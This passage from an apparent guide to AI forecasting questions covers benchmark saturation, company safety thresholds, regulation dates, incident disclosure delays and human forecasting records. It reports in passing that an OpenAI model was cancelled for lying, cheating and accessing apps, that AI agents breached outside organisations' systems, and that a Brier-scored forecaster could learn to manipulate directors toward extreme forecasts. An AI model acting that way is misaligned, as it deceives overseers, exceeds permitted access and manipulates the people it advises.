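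Even a sound benchmark becomes useless for comparing forecasts once it saturates, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that there is little left to predict. When the best Tier 4 score was about 5%, in July 2025, two sensible forecasters could have disagreed by 50 percentage points about the following year. With the best score at 97.6%, they can disagree by only 2.4 points. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by people.

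METR's time horizon has no maximum, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its version 1.1 tasks. If one tool forecast 20 hours and another 200, METR's chart couldn't show which was closer. Testers can get more use from a benchmark by asking when the best score will first reach 50% or 90%, because forecasters can disagree about those dates long before the benchmark saturates.

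### Ranges and second sources

Many of these problems become less serious if forecasters give a range instead of the probability of passing a threshold. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. A threshold makes this imprecision a bigger problem because a small revision to a measurement can reverse the answer.

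Suppose tool A's central forecast for the longest time horizon is 14 hours, and it gives a 70% chance that the horizon will exceed 13. Tool B's central forecast is 9 hours, and it gives a 20% chance. Here are their scores if METR reports 15 hours and if it revises the figure to 12. The score for the central forecast is half the error in hours, as in the rule that the expert panel LEAP uses, and lower is better for both measures:

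| METR's figure | Brier score, A | Brier score, B | Central forecast score, A | Central forecast score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 12 hours | 0.49 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The revision turns a large win for A into a large win for B on the threshold question, but only reduces A's lead on the numerical question. When plausible answers run from 11 hours to more than 270, the tester should score the logarithms, or one extreme result could outweigh all the others. Fixed ranges also work, and the highest can be open-ended. Even if METR can't distinguish 20 hours from 200, a resolver could put both in a range labelled "over 16 hours".

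Asking about the same development through two sources can show whether a tool's good score depends on one organisation's method, but only if the sources are independent. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR, so using both would repeat METR's errors. Independent sources may also measure different things. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend would suggest. A tool that forecast METR's figures well and OpenAI's badly might be good at predicting benchmarks but not useful work. The tester could give each of the paired questions half the usual weight, since together they provide less evidence than two unrelated questions.

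A question that follows this advice might read:

> What will be the highest score on the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, as shown on ARC Prize's leaderboard at noon UTC on 31 March 2027? Give your 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. Only corrections that ARC Prize has made by then count. If ARC Prize changes the harness or replaces the games, use the last score from the original version. If the leaderboard is unavailable, use the latest archived copy from the previous 60 days. If there is none, the question is void.

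Question banks should rarely void questions, because doing so can bias the test. Organisations tend to replace a benchmark when models have improved so much that it no longer distinguishes between them. If a bank voids every question about a replaced benchmark, it will lose many of the cases in which AI progressed faster than people expected, and tools that underestimate progress will look better than they are. Using the last valid score to resolve these questions keeps those cases in the test.

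## What goes wrong with questions about company conduct, regulation and incidents?

In questions about company conduct, the developer decides what happens, writes the policy that the question refers to, and chooses when to tell the public, whereas outsiders usually measure AI capabilities, even if they keep changing their methods. Laws have published dates, but legislators can move those dates. Incidents may stay secret until long after a question has closed.

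### Company conduct: thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks since 2023. The policy lists capabilities that would call for stronger precautions, and forecasters ask when Anthropic will report reaching one. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) concerns "CBRN risk level 4", a level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stays open until 2036. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) covers levels 4 and 5 for AI research and stays open until 2041. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and replaced those levels with differently worded thresholds. To resolve either question, someone must now decide which new threshold corresponds to which old level.

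Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs) caused a similar problem. The term originally covered both models and safeguards, but in October 2024 Anthropic restricted it to safeguards. The Manifold market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* still described ASL-3 as a type of system. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The person resolving the market proposed Yes, but another user objected that Anthropic was not claiming that the model was ASL-3. Both readings were reasonable. The problem is worse for ASL-4, because Anthropic no longer defines safeguard levels for future models. Traders on *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* were still betting on dates up to 2030.

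A company can change what a threshold means without renaming it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July, and three of them changed or clarified the threshold for automated AI research. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), readers of the February version could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers. In April, Anthropic specified the first meaning. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

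In the current version, the threshold can be met in two ways. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate (two years' progress in one), plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more compute normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

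Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity in 2026 but overall progress continued at its usual pace. A question opened in March could resolve Yes on one reading of the February policy but would clearly resolve No under the July version. The question writer could have prevented this by quoting the definition and its version number.

The words "or expect" mattered in November. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, Anthropic warned in a share-offering document of 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold, and by 10 November had decided that it was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the later document, in which Anthropic bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had published a safety report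 on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A question about the company would have resolved Yes, but the filing alone didn't settle FutureSearch's question about Anthropic's models.

A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports. OpenAI uses its own scale, so a question about whether "any leading developer" has crossed its self-improvement threshold would treat two quite different announcements as the same event. A safer question would name one company and one definition:

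> Will Anthropic state by 31 May 2027, in a system card, Risk Report or securities filing, that a named model meets the automated AI research threshold in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy? Statements about the company's overall progress do not count. If Anthropic has changed the threshold, a statement about the new one counts only if two of three resolvers, named before the question opens, judge that the model also meets the version 3.4 threshold. If Anthropic makes no qualifying statement, for whatever reason, the answer is No.

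### Company conduct: pauses, delays and promises

"Pause" needs a definition as much as any threshold does. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, but only on models meant for release, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. In September, the company announced a broader pause, which many news outlets described as a halt to training its latest models. OpenAI's wording, which Press Trust of India quoted, covered training, evaluation and use "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training shortly before mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

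Metaculus had earlier asked whether a leading developer would announce a halt to all training runs above a certain size before 2026. If the same question had covered 2026, neither pause would clearly have counted, although someone relying on headlines might well have resolved it Yes. This version would be easier to resolve:

> Will OpenAI state publicly by 30 September 2027 that, between 1 January and 30 June 2027, it stopped reinforcement learning on an unreleased model for at least 14 consecutive days because of a safety or security concern? A pause can count even if OpenAI continued other training. Hardware faults and planned gaps between training runs do not count.

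Questions about delays are difficult for a different reason, which is that they need a planned date to measure against. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped a launch expected in October. The public seems to have learned of the plan and its cancellation together. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A question about whether "GPT-6.1 Astra" would be available by the end of the year would probably resolve No, while one about "the next Astra model" would resolve Yes. A tool that correctly predicted a delay of a few weeks could look wrong on the first question only because OpenAI changed the version number.

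Questions about whether a company has published a report are usually easier to resolve, because anyone can check. Anthropic has promised a Risk Report, its overall assessment of the danger from its models, every three to six months. FutureSearch notes that the latest one dates from August 2026, so the next is due by about February 2027. Questions about what a report leaves out are harder. Anthropic promises only to "aim to" minimise redactions, and it would be hard to show that it hadn't tried. If a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and leaves out important evidence, the policy requires an outside review, but Anthropic's own executives, board and trustees decide whether the omissions are serious enough to require one.

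Companies can also change a promise before they break it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days past its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. In the February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it also dropped its commitment to pause, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only in narrow circumstances, for instance when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-offering document to mean that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

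A question about whether Anthropic would break its old commitment to pause therefore no longer applied, just as a survey question became void when OpenAI removed a risk category. Voiding such questions would be a mistake, because a company's decision to weaken a promise is one of the things a ministry would most want forecast. The question should instead offer three answers: the company keeps the promise, breaks it, or weakens it first.

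Questions about a company's conduct are easier to resolve when the evidence comes from outside the company. Good Judgment Open's *Will shares of Anthropic trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* (2025) counts public trading whether Anthropic sells new shares, lists existing ones or merges with a listed company, but excludes trading in tokens or derivatives. Anthropic still controls the decision, but the answer will depend on a stock exchange's records rather than on how Anthropic words its announcements.

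### When the forecast affects the decision

Suppose a ministry asks Claude how likely Anthropic is to delay its next model, and Claude says 80%. The ministry can't tell whether this is an ordinary estimate from public evidence, or whether it reflects internal documents in Claude's training data or a habit of describing Anthropic as cautious. If Anthropic's managers are consulting Claude about the release, the ministry also can't tell whether the forecast resembles the advice Claude is giving them.

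The score has the same ambiguity. A developer that controls the outcome can also make its tool's forecast come true. Few companies would delay a major model to improve a Brier score, but they could easily publish a report on Friday instead of Monday. Testers should therefore exclude a tool's forecasts about its own developer from the ranking, but could still compare them with forecasts from rival tools given the same documents.

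A forecast from an independent tool can also change what happens. Forethought argues in a footnote that AI forecasters would need to be very trusted before such self-affecting prophecies became a serious problem, which leaves plenty of time to prepare. That seems right for elections or economic growth, which depend on millions of people. But forecasts may affect company decisions much sooner, because only a few executives need to trust the tool.

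Here is an invented example. A company's directors treat a tool's forecast as advice on whether to hold back a model. If the forecast is 0%, there is a 20% chance that they hold it back. If it is 100%, the chance is 80%, and in between it rises in proportion. The only forecast that matches its own effect is 50%. These are the expected Brier scores:

| Forecast that the company will hold back the model | Actual chance after the forecast | Expected Brier score |
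|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The accurate forecast gets the worst score of the three, so the tool scores best by giving an extreme forecast and pushing the directors towards it. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A developer who trained a forecaster on many such questions could unintentionally teach it to influence people.

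The simplest remedy is to keep the forecasts sealed until the company has decided. This works well for questions used only to rank tools. It works poorly when the ministry wants to act on a forecast, because officials can't respond to a warning they aren't allowed to see.

### Regulation: calendars and amendments

Questions about laws are often harder than they look, but sometimes they are easier. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most powerful models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A question asked in December 2026 about whether it would take effect on schedule would mainly test whether a tool can look up a date. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a question about whether it would pass an AI law in 2026 had an almost certain answer from the start.

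Dates set by law are less reliable the further ahead they are. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. She signed it in December on the understanding that they would amend it, and the amended version set a later date. Under the EU's AI Act, duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were originally to start on 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

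The postponement became law six days before the first deadline. A tool that relied on the original act in mid-2025 and gave a 98% chance that the duties would start on time would have scored 0.96, close to the worst possible, while one that accounted for the political pressure for a delay and gave 60% would have scored 0.36. The question is therefore a fairly good test of whether a tool accounts for politics as well as legal texts, provided the tester asks it early enough, since anyone who read the news would have known the answer by late July 2026.

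The question writer has to choose the legal event carefully. The European Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the member states agree on it, and the *Official Journal* publishes it. Even then, it may enter into force years before all of its duties apply. The amending law also tightened some rules, adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. A question about whether the EU would "weaken" the AI Act would therefore have no clear answer. A question about one date is much safer:

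> Will the *Official Journal of the European Union* publish an act between 1 January and 1 December 2027 that postpones the start of the AI Act's duties for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III until after 2 December 2027? Proposals, votes and political agreements do not count, nor does an act that only removes systems from the list.

A question about a single day can also miss the kind of event it was written to track. One question in *AI safety forecasting questions* is how many European countries will have ChatGPT or GPT-4 banned on 1 January 2025. Italy's privacy regulator had restricted ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. A similar ban in 2024 would not have counted if it ended before 1 January.

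### Regulation: base rates and enforcement

The US Congress enacts about 2% of the bills its members introduce, so a forecaster who knows nothing else about a bill should start near that figure. The right starting point rises quickly as a bill advances. Suppose that, out of 1,000 bills, 150 get through committee, 60 pass one chamber, 30 pass both and 25 become law. The chance of becoming law is then 2.5% for a new bill, 17% after committee, 42% after one chamber and 83% after both. A tester comparing tools should favour bills that have passed one chamber, since sensible forecasters can disagree about them.

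A bill's number may also be a poor guide to its contents. Legislators often insert AI provisions into large bills that are likely to pass, such as the annual US defence bill. In 2025, a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws passed the House of Representatives as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 and passed the rest of the bill. A forecast based on how often major budget bills pass would have been right about the bill but could have been wrong about the moratorium. The question should therefore describe the provision and cover any bill that contains it.

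Enforcement questions may stay at No for years. A law has to start to apply, a company has to break it, and officials have to notice, investigate and hear the company's defence. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest ones in August 2023. The Commission imposed its first fine under that law in December 2025, after about two years of proceedings against the social network X. The timetable for AI could be just as slow, and a settlement may mean that no court ever decides whether the company broke the law. An enforcement question needs to say what happens then:

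> By 31 December 2027, will New York's attorney general file a civil action under the RAISE Act, or publicly announce a settlement of alleged violations of the act? The date of the filing or announcement determines whether it met the deadline. Investigations, warning letters and actions under other laws do not count.

A No would leave the ministry unsure whether companies had obeyed the law or the state had not enforced it. The ministry could learn more by adding questions about earlier steps, such as whether the state asks a developer for documents and makes the request public. Those questions would also give a tester some results before the first lawsuit, though the results would not be fully independent.

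### Incidents: the delay before disclosure

In 2026, AI developers took months to make several security incidents public:

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public or was confirmed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached outside organisations | From April | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest breach |
| A Google model caused a breach | May | September | 93 to 152 days |
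| An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal | June | September | 63 to 121 days |

Suppose a question had asked whether a leading developer's AI would access an outside organisation's systems without permission between 1 April and 30 June. If the resolver had relied on confirmed public reports available on 30 June, the question could have resolved No, because none of these three cases would have counted even though all of them had already happened. In that case, a tool that gave a 90% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01 (lower is better).

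Wrong answers of this kind don't cancel out, because the public record is much more likely to omit an incident that happened than to include one that didn't. Resolving questions early therefore tends to favour tools that underestimate danger. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes a similar delay with forecasts about capabilities, which outsiders may not be able to judge on time if the company keeps its most powerful systems internal.

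The remedy is for the bank to wait after the last day on which an incident can occur before resolving the question as No. If incidents occur evenly over six months and half of those still secret become public in each 60-day period, the public would know about 58% of them on the last day, 85% after a 90-day wait and 95% after a 180-day wait. These illustrative figures are optimistic, because some incidents never become public.

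Long waits are a problem for a ministry that has to choose a tool. With a 180-day wait after the period ends, a question covering January to June can't resolve as No until the end of December, and by then the developer may have replaced the tool. Scoring early would bias the comparison, because a question can resolve as Yes as soon as somebody confirms an incident but can't resolve as No until the wait is over. If the ministry scores only the questions that have resolved by September, all the incident questions it scores will be Yes, and the tool that gave the highest probabilities will look best. The ministry should wait and score the whole batch together.

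A question with a waiting period might read:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, will an AI agent operated by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI gain access to an outside organisation's computer system without that organisation's permission? The answer is Yes if the developer, the affected organisation or a government agency confirms by 31 December 2027 that such access happened during that period, and No otherwise.

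A tester who can't wait could ask whether anyone will *confirm* such an incident by 30 June. That question can resolve on time, but a good forecast has to combine two estimates. If there is a 70% chance of an incident and a 60% chance that any incident becomes public in time, the forecast should be 42%. The score then depends partly on how well the tool predicts whether companies will keep incidents secret. That is useful to test, but readers could mistake the 42% for the probability of an incident, which is 70%.

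New disclosure rules may shorten some delays without helping question writers much. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but those reports are confidential, and the office is to publish only anonymised summaries. Companies may also disclose incidents when they offer shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents in its prospectus. But a prospectus is meant to inform investors about risks to the business, so it might omit a serious near miss that cost nobody any money.

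### Counting incidents

To avoid judging individual incidents, some question writers rely on a database. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, that people submit and editors review. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news articles and group them into events. Both publish a count that a resolver can look up.

The number of AI incidents in a database depends on how many occur, the share that journalists cover, and the share of those that the database records. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Growth of 16% in each of the three factors would produce that increase. A tool could forecast the count well by predicting more press coverage and still be quite wrong about how much more dangerous AI had become.

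The unit of counting matters too. Anthropic's July disclosure concerned three organisations, which an editor might record as one incident or as three. The monitor's software could treat two articles about the same breach as separate events, or merge two different breaches. Late disclosures also increase the counts for earlier months, so a figure for April to June will probably be higher in December than it was on 30 June. A question about a count should fix both dates:

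> How many incidents with an incident date between 1 January and 30 June 2027 will the AI Incident Database list at noon UTC on 31 December 2027? Give your 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. Count each incident number once, as the database displays it at that time. If the database is unavailable, use the latest archived copy from the previous 60 days. If there is none, the question is void.

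This question would test whether a tool can forecast reporting about AI. To better measure the incidents themselves, a tester needs a source that companies must report to. US road-safety officials, for example, have required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021. The number of reported crashes also rises when more driverless cars are on the road, so the question should use crashes per mile wherever companies publish their mileage.

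## How accurate were people when AI questions resolved?

Despite these problems, more than 150 questions about AI have resolved clearly enough to score the forecasts. The human results give testers a baseline for AI tools. For example, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasters with ten professionals. The human results also show which questions separated good forecasters from bad ones, and which a simple rule would have answered just as well.

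### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The fullest recent record is AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, which 421 people answered. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though 80% of that group had five years or less.

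They also expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% thought so by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. So the results mostly measure how well people who already expected rapid progress could forecast one year of it.

This table compares their median forecasts with a simple rule, which is to assume that nothing will change from the starting value:

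| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
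| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion | $25.7 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.375 points | 0.175 points |

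The median beat the no-change rule on six of the seven questions, although on SWE-bench Verified the difference was small. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score on that benchmark to 71.7%, which didn't leave much room for improvement. The written explanations suggest that the large miss on Cybench happened because some people didn't extrapolate earlier scores and many thought AI companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would attract scrutiny.

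The two best forecasts, on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, look partly lucky. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before o3 came out and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median fell in between. The RE-Bench outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

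The revenue forecasts were too low partly because AI Digest had supplied an outdated figure for OpenAI. The three companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was probably nearer $6.4 billion than $4.7 billion. Many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected figure, but it grew about 4.8-fold. On the question about public concern, Epoch suspects that people chose round numbers like 1% or 2%, and a few expected job losses to push the figure above 5%.

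AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings under its 2023 safety framework:

| Risk | Increase in rating | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

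On the three questions that resolved, the median forecast had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from a forecast of 50% on every question. The fourth question didn't resolve because OpenAI removed the persuasion category. If it had resolved, the score across all four would have been 0.23 with a No or 0.28 with a Yes.

Forecasters made their biggest error on chemical and biological risks, perhaps partly because of how they read the criteria. Many argued that models would struggle to invent a novel threat, which Epoch thinks was right. But OpenAI's "high" level also covered models that meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat, and forecasters didn't expect that to happen within the year.

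Some people gave 80% intervals for the seven numerical questions. On six of them, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the outcome, but on the revenue question only 58% did. The average is about 77%, which is close to 80%. This is weak evidence of good calibration, because each question had over 100 intervals but there were only seven outcomes.

### Earlier rounds, 2021 to 2023

The professional forecasters whom Steinhardt's group commissioned in 2021 did much worse in their first year. They predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would be 12.7% in June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, outside their 90% interval. They also underestimated the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%. They were closer on video recognition (forecast 73.0%, result 75.3%) and slightly too optimistic about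 how well image classifiers would resist deliberately altered pictures (forecast 70.4%, result 66.6%).

The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day of the deadline. The best score before that was about 7%, so if the result had come out a day later, the same forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several groups on the same two benchmarks a year later. He ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself about equal at the top, followed by AI experts and then superforecasters from a 2022 tournament, with his commissioned forecasters last. The ranking rests on only two benchmarks, and the tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so Steinhardt judged its participants by whether a newer Metaculus forecast for 2024 made their predictions look too low. One forecaster commented that they had skipped the MMLU question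 because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. If others in that position had answered, their inside information would have looked like skill.

In May 2023, Metaculus reviewed its whole record on AI. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from 50%, did better, at 0.182. Responding to a critic who had called its performance "near chance", Metaculus pointed out that answering 50% every time would score 0.25. But 0.25 is an easy score to beat, since a constant guess close to the actual frequency of Yes can also do it.

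Results on the 64 questions can't show how good the crowd was. Metaculus simulated a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right, which still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The evidence from 88 numerical questions was stronger. For these, Metaculus in effect averaged the Brier score over every possible threshold. The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the range. Luck alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times.

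Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested for bias in the crowd's forecasts on 69 resolved questions by checking where each outcome fell in the forecast range. If the crowd had no bias, outcomes should fall evenly across that range. Overall they roughly did, but this was because opposite errors cancelled out. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

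Prieto doubts that all these measures are very informative about AI. One was the total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, some of which lack the chips AI developers use. He also found that the crowd did only slightly better than if it had spread its probability evenly, and worse than it did on Metaculus' numerical questions in general, even though there were prizes.

### Experts against superforecasters

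The 2022 tournament that Steinhardt used was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). FRI had 169 experts and superforecasters answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and try to persuade one another. It published a report in September 2025 on the 38 questions that had resolved. The results for AI, which Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises, were poor for everyone but worse for the superforecasters:

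| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved. If they count as only one piece of evidence, the typical ratio is about 3 to 1, which is hardly enough to say that experts are better at forecasting AI.

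The climate questions are another reason for caution, because experts also expected faster technological progress than superforecasters there, but this time it made them less accurate. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters said 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, experts answering in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters.

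Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals didn't beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

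### Forecasts for 2026

Questions put to LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, are also beginning to resolve. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

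That seems right for this benchmark, but the numbers are small. One reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. When the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved only two more than those four models combined.

On LEAP's spring 2026 question about METR's 80% time horizon, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, during the survey, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. This already exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

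In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his forecasts as a LEAP panelist and compared them with other people's. He forecast a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did, but the top score reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd thinks superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. He and most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

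Reviews made before the deadline, like this one, have the same kind of bias as scoring incident questions early. A forecast of the year's highest score can be shown to be too low as early as March, but it can't be shown to be too high until December. Todd's own forecast was $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which he suspects may be too high.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, also found her next forecasts too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she gives her median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 as 24 hours. The longest horizon measured when she made the forecast was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. By early March, her forecast already seemed clearly too low to her. That may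 be hard to confirm, because METR's tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Her other forecasts show how hard it can be to tell when a prediction has failed. She had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she recalls deciding that AI had proved her wrong. When she looked more closely, the case was less clear than she had assumed.

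Some people did expect too much. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and estimated that the quantities it covers were changing at about 65% of the predicted speed. They averaged over categories of prediction; averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. They later raised their estimate to about 75%. Even this scenario was too cautious about revenue. According to Todd, its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

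### One surprise behind many questions

Across these rounds, people mostly underestimated scores on capability benchmarks, though the AI Digest group underestimated them much less than the others did. Forecasts about AI's wider effects were too high for the number of research papers and the level of public concern, but much too low for revenue.

Many of the recent misses may come from a single mistake, so they don't necessarily show that forecasters should expect more progress. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts turned out too low on one benchmark after another. If progress had slowed, the same forecasts might all have been too high.

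A tool that always expects more from AI than people do would have beaten the human baseline on most of these benchmarks without reasoning any better. A tester could check for this by including questions on which people's forecasts tend to be too high, such as those about public opinion. For example, an accurate forecaster at the start of 2025 would have given a higher figure than the AI Digest median for revenue and a lower one for public concern.

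### Near-term accuracy and long-term disputes

In the AI Digest survey, near-term accuracy gave little indication of whose long-term view of AI to believe. Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. The first group tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. On Epoch's score for the five benchmarks, where higher is better, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059. This difference is tiny on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

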